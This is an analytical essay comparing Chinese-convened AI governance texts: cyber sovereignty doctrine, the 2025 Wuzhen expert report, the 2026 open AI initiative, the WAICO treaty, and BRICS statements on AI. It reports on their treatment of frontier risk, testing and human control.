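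Wuzhen can hardly be credited even with the part that succeeded. The 2013 agreement came a year before the first Wuzhen Summit, and a UN summit in Tunis had already recognised in 2005 that internet policy is a sovereign right of states. Western governments could sign the same wording as China because the principle was already in the UN Charter and because they read it narrowly, as jurisdiction over servers and cables, while China read it as covering what people may see.

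Critics think the doctrine is mainly a justification for censorship. In the Carnegie Endowment essay *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) observes that few countries at first copied China's system for blocking foreign websites, but that internet shutdowns and content blocking have since spread to democracies such as India and Indonesia as well as to Iran and Russia. Basu attributes this spread primarily to domestic politics rather than to copying from China. In Simmons and colleagues' terms, this explanation is closer to the null hypothesis than to diffusion.

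Chinese scholars defend cyber sovereignty as ordinary sovereignty extended to the internet, and as protection for countries that had no say in how it is run. This argument gained force in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Basu concedes some of it, noting that the United States also shaped the internet's rules to benefit its own companies. The defence is strongest on representation, but it doesn't explain why a country that wants a vote on internet standards should also need other countries' help in suppressing separatist writing.

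Basu expects the same limits for AI, with developing countries using Chinese technology and attending Chinese seminars without fully accepting China's view of the state. Basu also wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the new institutions China proposed, but that claim is now out of date because the WAICO agreement was signed two months later. Still, a government can join a body that promises training and computing power without sharing China's views on censorship.

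### Sovereignty comes first, then safety

The older doctrine carried over into Chinese writing on AI, partly through the same institutions. The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, Wuhan University and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations issued a paper on cyber sovereignty at Wuzhen in 2019. In 2024 all three were among the fifteen Chinese institutions behind the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, which the WIC published. The report lists national sovereignty first among both its ten key issues and its principles.

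The Shanghai Academy and its partners cited the Bletchley Declaration and the safety commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul, including testing by outsiders. But the English version calls the Bletchley Park summit the "Global AI Security Summit" and its declaration the first on "AI security", because "safety" was translated into Chinese as *anquan*, which also means "security", and then back into English. Loss of control gets half a sentence, under the heading "Human-Machine Emotions and Bioethics", next to people's emotional attachment to chatbots.

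A year later, experts working under the WIC reversed the order, putting safety ahead of sovereignty. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) describes safety as the "foremost objective" of a global system and discusses national sovereignty mostly in connection with the needs of developing countries. Its authorship partly explains the difference. The World Internet Conference (2025), which released the report at Wuzhen on 8 November, describes Zeng Yi as co-chair of its AI committee and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at Cambridge who runs a programme on the future of AI.

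The writing group consisted of staff from the WIC and Chinese research institutes. About sixty other people contributed or commented. They came from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, the AI developer MiniMax and many Chinese universities, and from institutions in Britain, Germany, Russia, Brazil and Sri Lanka. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek.

The English text shows signs of translation. Zeng and colleagues put American private investment in AI in 2024 at roughly $10.9 billion and China's at $930 million. The Stanford index they cite gives figures ten times as large for both. Tenfold errors are common when people convert numbers from Chinese, which uses units of a hundred million. If the original draft was in Chinese, the hazards the experts describe are a better guide to their meaning than the English words "safety" and "security".

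### What the experts feared and proposed

Zeng and colleagues write that AI may threaten "even human survival", and that the danger grows as the technology approaches artificial general intelligence (systems that match people across most tasks) and possibly superintelligence (systems that far exceed them). Their examples include failures that spread across energy, transport and finance, and autonomous weapons that escape control and lead a government to misjudge an attack. They want states to agree on "jointly addressing the risks of AI technology running out of human control".

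They recommend several practical measures to go with that agreement:

- **Joint testing.** Countries would regularly test the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models together and publish the results. They would build shared testing platforms and accept each other's certificates in high-risk fields.
- **Monitoring of frontier models.** An international network would track new capabilities, and developers would disclose what their models can do and report safety incidents.
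- **Rules for critical resources.** Governments would coordinate how they manage computing power, data, chips and open-source algorithms, so that fewer dangerous capabilities spread.
- **Emergency intervention.** When a catastrophic risk appears, countries could act together to suspend hazardous research, stop a deployment or cut off money and technology.

The Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi declarations contain nothing like the last measure. The nearest Western precedent is the commitment companies made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep severe risks below a threshold. Under that commitment each company decides when to stop, whereas Zeng and colleagues would have governments decide together in a UN-centred system.

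They name an existing institution as a model for nearly everything they propose, and some of these models are weaker than the proposals need.

| Proposal | Models that Zeng and colleagues cite | What those models can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement on preventing loss of control | Biological and chemical weapons conventions | Ban the weapons; only the chemical convention has inspectors |
| Monitoring of frontier models | International Atomic Energy Agency; treaty on early notice of nuclear accidents | Inspect nuclear material under agreements with states; require prompt warning |
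| Rules for critical resources | World Trade Organization; UN aviation and shipping agencies | Settle trade disputes; set technical standards |
| Emergency intervention | Emergency committee of the World Health Organization | Advise the organisation's head, whose recommendations do not bind states |

The health committee is a poor precedent for suspending anything because it can only recommend that a country act, and many countries have ignored such advice in a pandemic. Zeng and colleagues do not say who would declare an AI emergency, what evidence would be enough, or what would happen if the state hosting the dangerous research refused to stop it. They suggest that a UN platform could gain oversight powers and that conventions could gradually make its rules binding. For now, that leaves the most important question to the United States and China.

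### Borrowing, with alterations

The report is good evidence of traceable borrowing, the second of the five steps. Its list of earlier work includes the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement, the Paris statement and the companies' Seoul commitments. Zeng and colleagues also cite the published safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and correctly describe them as linking a model's capabilities to its risks. When they recommend joint testing, they point to an exercise that the British AI Security Institute had publicised, in which several national institutes tested AI agents together, but they complain that only a limited number of countries take part.

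Zeng also provides a personal connection, as a member of the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*. Zeng and colleagues cite the report as an example of scientists assessing frontier risks together.

Some of the safety language came from China rather than the West. Zeng and colleagues credit Chinese government documents with guidelines for "trustworthy AI" to prevent loss of control, and their own recommendation uses almost the same words. They also offer China's 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content as a reference for other countries, so a Chinese-convened venue is trying to spread a norm abroad.

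Their use of Western material fits Acharya's idea of localisation unusually well, because they undoubtedly knew the originals. They retained testing and monitoring from that material and added the UN as the central authority, a system of duties that vary with a country's wealth and technical ability, and criticism of export controls and "small cliques" of states. They also stress how few countries have had a voice, citing UN figures showing that 118 of its 193 members had taken part in none of seven major initiatives on AI governance. A Western safety researcher could accept most of the chapter on major risks and still dispute the politics around it.

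But it is an expert report, intended only as a reference. Some contributors worked for state bodies, including CNNIC, but no government endorsed it. China had accepted a few of its premises elsewhere. At Bletchley Park it signed a declaration with a passage on "issues of control", and in 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement goes nearly as far as an international power to halt research, which no government has accepted. As evidence about Chinese policy, the report shows that specialists can publish such a proposal in English at an officially backed event.

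### The open AI initiative of 2026

The next Wuzhen Summit, from 2 to 5 November 2026, ended four days before the Paris Call. Its main text was the Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open Artificial Intelligence. According to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026), the initiative has 18 proposals under four headings: openness and development, security and trustworthiness, dialogue and governance, and mutual benefit and inclusiveness. Ministerial-level officials from nearly twenty countries met during the summit, but the conference itself issued the initiative, and official accounts name no government that signed it. The authorities did promote it, for example in 网信上海's *一图读懂｜全球AI如何“开源开放”？* (2026), a poster of the 18 proposals from the account of Shanghai's internet regulator.

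The proposals the organisers publicised are about access. *乌镇峰会发布开放AI行动倡议 推动算力数据共建共享* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese financial news agency Cailian (财联社), reports the initiative's warning that only a few countries and companies can build large foundation models. The proposed remedies are shared pools of computing power and high-quality datasets, a seed fund for open-source projects, and support for developing countries that want to adapt open models to local needs. *乌镇新声* (陈, 2026), an article for a Zhejiang news site, explains that the initiative treats openness as public infrastructure for AI and as the starting point for governing it.

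None of these accounts mentions joint testing, monitoring of frontier models, loss of control or a power to suspend research. The omission is weak evidence about the text, because "security and trustworthiness" could cover any of these and a news summary has no room for all 18 proposals. It is better evidence of what the organisers emphasised. A year after the WIC's own experts had put safety first, the organisers chose openness as the summit's theme and presented access as the main news.

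The two documents also treat the same resources differently. The 2025 report by Zeng and colleagues lists computing power, data and open-source algorithms as "highly sensitive areas" where rules should limit the spread of misuse. The 2026 initiative aims to pool computing power and data and to spread open models. These aims are compatible in principle, and the 2025 report also recommends sharing technology with poorer countries, provided the transfer is "controllable and secure". Whether the aims are compatible in practice depends on that condition. Once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anybody can copy them, and no emergency committee can recall them.

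Chinese developers on stage in Wuzhen spoke frankly about the added risks of open models. 光明网's *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全* (2026), a report from the state-run Guangming website, quotes Liu Dayiheng, who leads the work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, as saying that developers cannot withdraw open models, that these models lack the external filters that protect a hosted service, and that third parties may get round their safeguards. Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, agreed that openness can enlarge safety problems, though closed models have them too, and said that colleagues were limiting some abilities of the company's open models. If DeepSeek does this consistently, it would have more practical effect than most declarations. Gao did not say which abilities were being limited or who checks that the limits are applied.

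Commercial interest, however, favors open models. Alibaba, a founder of the WIC, has released more than 460 of them, and both Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters in Zhejiang, the province that hosts the summit. An initiative to get the world to build on open models therefore also promotes theirs. That doesn't make the case for access insincere. According to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026), a farmer-advice service in Uganda runs on Alibaba's Qwen because it was cheaper, easier to adapt and better at local languages.

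Premier Li Qiang's remarks on security at the opening were about security between states. *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026) reports that he promised to respect other countries' "legitimate cybersecurity concerns" and opposed a "digital iron curtain", a phrase most likely aimed at Western restrictions on Chinese technology. This language comes from the sovereignty debate and has little to do with safety problems such as a model deceiving its operators.

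Frontier risks were still discussed at Wuzhen. The summit also released a separate study of frontier AI safety, on how people perceive the risks and how to govern them jointly, according to a Xinhua report on the closing day (唐, *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会闭幕 达成多项成果共识*, 2026). At a forum on law, a University of Macau professor warned that badly governed AI could endanger human survival (光明网, *法治护航智能向善 全球共绘AI治理新图景*, 2026). Experts could therefore still raise the subject in studies and side meetings, while China used the initiative for the message it wanted other governments to hear.

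Some participants think a forum like this should not try to do more. Hu Naying, of a Chinese government research academy, contributed to the 2025 report. Hu told 龚, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展*, that bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union should write technical standards and Wuzhen should bring people together to build consensus. But Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the Union's study group on security, told the same reporters that he hoped Wuzhen would do more to coordinate standards.

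Zeng Yi also returned to Wuzhen. Zeng's remarks in *开放协作托举人工智能普惠发展* (2026), published by the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), are more modest than those reported the year before. Zeng warned that current models are prone to misalignment and harmful output, and called for governance over the whole life of a system. Zeng added that developing countries should set up ways to assess AI risks even if they have little computing power. That advice would fit the WIC's new theme better than an emergency brake, and a country could follow it without waiting for Washington or Beijing to agree.

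## From the Global AI Governance Initiative to the World AI Cooperation Organization

Experts at the World Internet Conference could propose an international power to halt research because no government had to endorse it. China's official position is set out in three separate texts: the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, and the agreement that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. The legal form became firmer over time, but the safety content did not. The WAICO agreement, the only treaty of the three, has one general clause about risk. The day after the signing, China published much more specific language about frontier models in a conference statement that required no signatures.

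### The Initiative of October 2023

Xi Jinping announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. The Bletchley Park summit opened two weeks later, so the Initiative can't have been a response to the finished Bletchley Declaration, though Chinese diplomats may have seen drafts before the announcement.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) has a preamble and eleven suggestions to other countries. In the fifth, which contains most of the safety content, China calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and for "tiered and category-based management", which means stricter rules for riskier kinds of AI. China also says developers should make their systems more explainable and predictable, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".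 In the third suggestion, it asks countries to work together against misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, and asks major powers to be prudent with military AI.

The Bletchley Declaration also covers testing, misuse and control. But governments at Bletchley specified the hazard and called it potentially catastrophic, whereas the Initiative mentions only "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". The Initiative's clause on human control is between one on data accuracy and one on traceability. Readers could take it as a warning about runaway systems, or as a demand that someone always be answerable for what a system does. The clause's wording is probably Chinese in origin, since a government-appointed committee had put nearly the same words into China's ethical norms for AI in September 2021.

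Other clauses have no counterpart in the Bletchley Declaration. Under the initiative, anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. China opposes using AI for "intervening in other countries' internal affairs", for manipulating public opinion and for spreading disinformation. It also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and disrupting supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The United States had tightened its export controls on AI chips the day before Xi's announcement, so these last two objections were apparently aimed at Washington.

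These clauses come from the same doctrine as cyber sovereignty, and one of them is awkward for safety researchers. It covers using AI to spread disinformation in a foreign election, which few people would defend. But a government could also invoke it against a foreign chatbot that answers questions about that government's political prisoners, because the text refers to "social order" as well as sovereignty and does not define interference.

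In the last suggestion of its Global AI Governance Initiative, China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an international institution to govern AI. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the institution China later created, is outside the UN system.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

The organisers of the World AI Conference in Shanghai published the next text, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), on 26 July 2025. Most of its thirteen points are about applications, data, energy and infrastructure, and the tenth is about safety.

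That point is more practical than the Initiative. It keeps the tiers and categories, and adds a "risk testing and evaluation system", shared information about threats, an emergency response, secure development standards and a way of tracing AI services to prevent misuse. Elsewhere the plan calls for public bodies to assess the safety of their AI systems regularly. It also encourages leading AI countries to build platforms for "mutual recognition" of safety assessments, so that a test in one country would count in another. Mutual recognition may be the most useful of these ideas, because a poor country could rely on testing done elsewhere.

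However, the sentence about keeping AI under human control is gone, and only the word "controllability" remains, in lists of desirable qualities. The omission may mean little, since Xi returned to the full phrase a year later, but it is a reason not to treat the Chinese texts as one steadily developing position.

The political language is also milder. Respect for national sovereignty is still a principle, but the text does not mention interference in other countries' affairs or exclusive groups. Opposition to coercive measures has softened into a wish to "reduce and remove technology barriers". China had reason to be less combative in a text for a conference full of foreign delegations than in a statement it made alone.

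Five months earlier, the Paris summit had issued a declaration that didn't mention testing models. By the summer of 2025, the latest text from a Chinese-convened venue therefore contained more on testing and risk grading than the latest one from the summit series. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that Western countries have gradually played down AI safety in their international agendas, citing the Paris and New Delhi summits as examples. The contrast is fair as far as the wording goes, but it leaves out that China endorsed both declarations, and that India co-chaired the Paris summit and chaired the one in New Delhi.

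The plan is also weak as a plan of action. It sets no deadlines, names no responsible offices, and relies mostly on verbs such as "explore", "promote" and "encourage". It does not define the risk levels. The ministers in Seoul had not agreed on thresholds either, but they had at least named the dangerous capabilities that a threshold would measure.

At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. The plan itself does not mention one and describes the UN as the "main channel" for its work.

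### What the WAICO agreement creates

A year later the proposal had become a treaty. Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, examined the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to all, create fair conditions for international cooperation, narrow the gap in access, and address risks together while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI".

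Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists its tasks. It will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and help them build capacity. It will align development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and support joint research and open-source software. It will promote convergence with the UN's work and cooperate with other international organisations.

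Safety is one of WAICO's purposes, but none of these functions involves testing models, inspecting developers, collecting incident reports or responding to emergencies. Human control and graded risk, which China had included in its earlier texts, do not appear in either list. Any safety work would most likely come through the function on rules and standards, because a technical standard can require a test. But member states could instead use that function only to make their systems compatible.

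WAICO has two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes decisions and elects its own chair, taking geographical balance into account, and the Secretariat carries out those decisions. According to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, the Council can also admit observers and set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. It could therefore create a safety committee without amending the treaty.

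The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must be present. With 29 members, the quorum would be 20, and if all 20 voted, 14 votes would carry a decision. Magliveras puts it at 13, which is just under two-thirds. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would carry a decision if all 26 voted. The voting rules that Magliveras describes give China no veto and no extra votes, so the other members could outvote it.

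The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, and China's Foreign Ministry confirmed in November that China had ratified. Signatories become voting members only when they ratify, and the Council approves applications from states that want to join. Magliveras points out that with three members, two would make a quorum, and worries that a single vote could then decide matters. That would happen only if the other member abstained, since one vote out of two is less than two-thirds. The underlying concern is still reasonable, because a handful of early members could write the rules of procedure before most of the founders had a vote.

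The most definite duty Magliveras finds is that members must pay annual contributions. These are scaled to their payment classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for post, which has ten classes and a special one for the least developed countries. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and settle what it owes. WAICO may also take money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's aims. An AI developer could therefore help fund the body that coordinates rules about AI, and the treaty relies on the Council's judgement to guard against this.

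Magliveras suggests that WAICO might produce binding rules, which could take the form of principles and guidelines without a further treaty. This seems optimistic, because the functions in Article 3 are to align, coordinate, promote and cooperate. It would be strange to leave a power to bind sovereign states implicit, especially in an organisation whose members joined on a promise that their sovereignty would be respected.

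### Who has signed

Eight more countries signed after the first 29, bringing the total to 37. Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Dominica signed on 30 July, a day before the other seven. SESEC's list of all 37 uses its own regional grouping, which places Russia in Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
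| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

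The Foreign Ministry's figure in November was 38 founding members, so at least one more country has probably signed since.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries hold nearly half of the world's territory and people. On current figures, their share of the world's population is lower, at about two-fifths, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of those people. More important for rules about frontier AI, China is the only member whose companies build models near the frontier.

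Thailand's prime minister spoke at the conference the next day, but Thailand is not on the list. India sent officials to the conference but was the only founding member of BRICS not to join the organisation, according to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* (2026), published in the Indian magazine India's World. The article attributes the decision to worries about Chinese influence over critical technology and to the state of India's relations with China.

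### Safety at the 2026 World AI Conference

Xi opened the conference on 17 July. Risk was the second of four themes in his speech (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026). He called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI "is always under human control". He also distinguished between "inherent and secondary" risks, terms close to those in China's domestic safety framework.

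In the same passage Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". This repeated the complaint about technology barriers, now in the section on safety. The complaint was topical because in June the US Commerce Department had briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, as India's World recounts. The two halves of Xi's passage are in tension, because a country that took the dangers of a powerful model seriously might well limit who could use it. Xi did not say how to tell a justified restriction from an overstretched one.

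The chair's statement is the longest treatment of safety. A chair's statement is a host's own summary of a meeting, and delegations do not have to endorse it. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) has fifteen points, and four of them deal with danger:

- **General risk (point 7).** Countries should develop "technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response systems", grade risks by tier and category, prevent abuse, and keep AI under human control.
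- **Frontier models (point 8).** More capable AI threatens critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. Leading companies should "advance R&D with prudence", build in "necessary guardrails" and deploy frontier models safely.
- **Agents (point 9).** AI systems that act on their own need defined limits on what they may decide and do, along with ways to trace their behaviour and raise an alarm.
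- **Crime and terrorism (point 10).** Countries should jointly prevent misuse by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals, and set up crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale".

Neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan mentions frontier models. In the point about them, China names a hazard, says what it threatens and addresses the companies responsible. The New Delhi declaration, five months earlier, did none of these things. China also uses the phrase "security of and in the use of ICTs" (information and communications technologies), which comes from the title of the UN working group that negotiated over state behaviour online from 2021 to 2025. Chinese drafters apparently treated the threat from frontier AI as part of a subject on which agreed UN language already existed.

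Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, cited the emergency system as a sign of this year's greater emphasis on risk. In *2026世界人工智能大会推动AI全球治理从倡议驶向行动* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, Xiao said that AI had advanced very fast over the past year and had brought many safety hazards. The 2025 plan had already called for an emergency response.

The phrase "on a global scale" appears in the point about terrorists and criminals, so the global mechanism it describes is for misuse. The general point about risk, which includes human control, does not specify whether the emergency systems should be national or international. Neither point includes a power to suspend research or stop a deployment, which Zeng and colleagues had proposed at Wuzhen in November 2025. The official emergency language can't have come from their report, because the Action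 Plan had used it four months earlier. If anything, the experts expanded on an official theme.

The statement contains no equivalent of the testing systems in the earlier Initiative and Action Plan, though it supports mutual recognition of standards, including security standards.

| | Initiative, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 | WAICO agreement, 2026 | Chair's statement, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
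| Who stands behind it | China | Conference organisers | 29 states at first, more since | The Chinese chair |
| Human control | AI "always" under it | "Controllability" | Not in purposes or functions | AI "always" under it |
| Graded risk | Yes | Yes | Not in purposes or functions | Yes |
| Testing | System based on risk levels | Testing system, shared recognition of results | Not in purposes or functions | None |
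| Misuse | Terrorists, extremists, criminals | General | Only as part of "risks" | Terrorists, extremists, criminals |
| Emergency response | None | To be developed | Not in purposes or functions | Yes; global for misuse |
| Sovereignty | Duty on suppliers; no interference | General principle | General principle | Only where it describes WAICO |
| Technology barriers | Opposes monopolies and coercion | "Reduce and remove" them | "Non-discriminatory" conditions | Fair competition, stable supply chains |

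The phrase about human control has since appeared in Britain's November 2026 plan for a Manchester Compact. Nothing suggests that British officials took it from Beijing, and the idea is simple enough that they could have reached it independently. The similarity may still help Britain in the G20, where China would find it hard to reject a sentence that Xi had spoken four months earlier.

The conference produced two further documents, a plan for cooperation and development and a plan on ethics. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology helped to guide the ethics plan, which covers the whole life of an AI system and sorts risks into categories and tiers. Xinhua's fuller Chinese report, *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* (2026), says the ministry intends to encourage research on explainability, privacy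 and the correction of bias, help developing countries to govern AI ethics, press companies along the supply chain to settle who is responsible for what, and bring ethics into schools. These measures mostly address harms from ordinary use, and neither report mentions catastrophe or loss of control.

### Rival order, UN partner or display

SESEC regards WAICO as the product of years of Chinese work towards "an alternative governance architecture". The business news service Caixin Global (2026) stresses that WAICO operates outside the UN system and reflects an ambition to lead on global standards. A stronger view is that China built WAICO to weaken Western rules. For that to work, members would have to align their standards through Shanghai and come to depend on Chinese models and cloud services, until Western requirements no longer set the terms of trade. According to India's World, this dependence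 could outlast most diplomatic agreements because it becomes part of everyday systems.

Several facts support the idea of a rival order. China moved from an institution inside the UN framework to one outside it. The treaty gives WAICO a role in standards, and no Western country has joined. Xi also promised AI application centres with six regional groups, including ASEAN and the African Union, which would give Chinese technology a presence well beyond WAICO's members.

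But some WAICO members seem to be joining several initiatives rather than choosing a side. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD-linked group that SESEC compares with WAICO. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI, three weeks before it signed the agreement in Shanghai.

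It is also unclear which Western rules WAICO would weaken. As of July 2026, the latest summit declaration contained nothing on severe harm or loss of control that a rival could undermine. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it applies to companies that sell in Europe regardless of what the Council in Shanghai decides. WAICO could weaken the Act only slowly, through standards and market share, and it has not yet adopted a standard.

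Chinese officials and scholars present the organisation as a complement to the UN. *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (Yao, 2026), by the Fudan scholar Yao Xu, describes it as a standing platform where countries can discuss policy, coordinate rules and run projects, within a system that has the UN at its core. Consistent with this, the treaty commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to convergence with the UN's work on AI, and the UN could become an observer if the Council agreed.

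António Guterres's presence at the signing suggests that the UN's leadership did not regard WAICO as hostile, but a secretary-general cannot commit member states by attending. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the next day's speeches combines the remarks of Guterres and three national leaders into a single paragraph of praise, so it does not show what Guterres himself endorsed.

China can also work with the UN while competing with the West. Magliveras, citing Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, notes a suggestion that China will use WAICO's work to influence UN discussions. If 38 countries agreed on a position in Shanghai first, they would carry weight in the General Assembly, and China could accurately describe this as support for the UN. Magliveras thinks the UN created this opening by failing to regulate AI when it should have.

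Some participants were more dismissive at a private dialogue that the Brookings Institution helped to run on 23 July, a week after the signing. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports, without naming them, that they described WAICO as "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They pointed to the small number of high-level signatories and the lack of Western and African ones. One suggestion was that China had done more for poorer countries by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

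The remark about Africa is wrong, since ten of the 29 founders are African. The remark about rank is partly right. The deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan signed in July, which is respectable for a new technical body, but ambassadors signed for five of the eight later countries and a chargé d'affaires signed for Vietnam. The legal form is the strongest evidence that the organization is more than display. China could have held a ceremony for another declaration, but it chose a treaty with a secretariat, compulsory contributions and a year's notice to leave, and ratified it within about four months.

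On safety, though, the sceptics at Brookings have the stronger argument so far. A government can join WAICO, pay its dues and meet every obligation that Magliveras describes without testing any models or changing any safety rules. The specific language about frontier models is in a chair's statement, and the treaty gives nobody the task of carrying it out. The Council could begin to change this at its first session by setting up a working group on shared safety assessments, which China's own 2025 plan had already proposed.

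## BRICS, compared with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and APEC

China chose the wording of its own proposals for AI governance, but in BRICS it has to agree every sentence with ten other governments, including India, which has stayed out of WAICO. China also belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), alongside Russia, India, Iran and several Central Asian states, and to APEC, alongside the United States. The leaders of all three groups adopted texts on AI between July and November 2025, and comparing these texts can show what changes when China negotiates with different governments. The comparison is rough because Russia is also in all three groups, and APEC is an economic forum whose texts would probably focus on growth whoever attended.

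### The Rio statement

BRICS leaders met in Rio de Janeiro on 6 and 7 July 2025 and adopted a statement on AI alongside their general declaration. D'Auria reported on the Brazilian chairmanship's website that Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, which are partner countries but not full members, also endorsed the AI statement.

The BRICS leaders' Rio statement covers only civilian AI. In its first guideline, the leaders put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and say that governments must avoid fragmentation and duplication "at all costs". Less than three weeks later, China proposed WAICO, a new organisation outside the UN. WAICO's defenders could reply that the statement also recognises "complementary roles" for other frameworks, but the ones it mentions are regional and multi-stakeholder bodies, and WAICO is neither.

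In their Rio statement, the BRICS leaders support each country's right to write its own rules and develop its own technology "while upholding fundamental rights". Unlike China's 2023 Initiative, the statement has no clause opposing the use of AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, so it is milder on sovereignty. The leaders also ask for easier access to "critical components", which presumably means chips, but they don't mention American export controls.

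On data and intellectual property, the BRICS leaders want developing countries to have fair access to good data, and technology to move across borders. But they also want copyright protection against unauthorised use by AI, with "fair remuneration mechanisms". That is a surprisingly strong demand from a group that includes China and India, whose developers need training data as much as anyone's. It probably came from the host, Brazil, whose Senate had passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would make developers pay for protected works.

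*BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025), from Brazil's public news agency, instead emphasized open-source development and UN leadership. The BRICS leaders present openness partly as a safety measure, because it lets outsiders "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" AI systems. They don't mention that nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, a drawback Chinese engineers later described at Wuzhen.

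### How much of it concerns safety

One of the Rio statement's 21 guidelines refers to safety in its title, and it makes up about 6 per cent of the guidelines' total words. A broader count that includes the guidelines on human oversight and artificial general intelligence (AGI) brings the share to about 13 per cent. Some governments would also count disinformation and discriminatory bias as safety problems, which would bring it to just under a quarter. Six guidelines deal with markets, data and access to technology, and five with equity and sustainable development.

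The hazards that the leaders had in mind matter more than the share. The safety guideline refers to "both immediate and long-term risks", but all its examples are of people misusing AI, through fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation.

The guideline on oversight calls for "ultimate authority and oversight from humans", which is close to China's phrase about keeping AI under human control. The phrase "harmonious human-machine relationship" in the same sentence also sounds Chinese, since harmony was the first of the AI principles that a Chinese government committee issued in 2019. The leaders could plausibly have borrowed this language from China, but they don't cite any Chinese document, or the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris declarations. The outside text they cite on ethics is UNESCO's recommendation, which everybody had already adopted.

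The most unusual guideline is the one devoted to AGI, a term the Bletchley Declaration does not use. BRICS leaders called for "a prudent approach", but the danger they describe is that a few actors will own AGI and everyone else will depend on them. They do not discuss whether the owners could control it.

In Rio, BRICS leaders called for independent audits, which sound like the external evaluations that ministers had backed in Seoul. But the auditors would be looking for bias, so a model could pass and still be very good at helping someone make a weapon.

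### India's chairmanship in 2026

BRICS spent much of 2026 divided over a war involving one of its members, Iran. Its foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May but could not agree on a joint statement, according to an Al Jazeera report quoted in *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026). India issued a chair's statement instead. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* reports that the chair's statement already stressed the opportunities of AI and wider access to AI resources.

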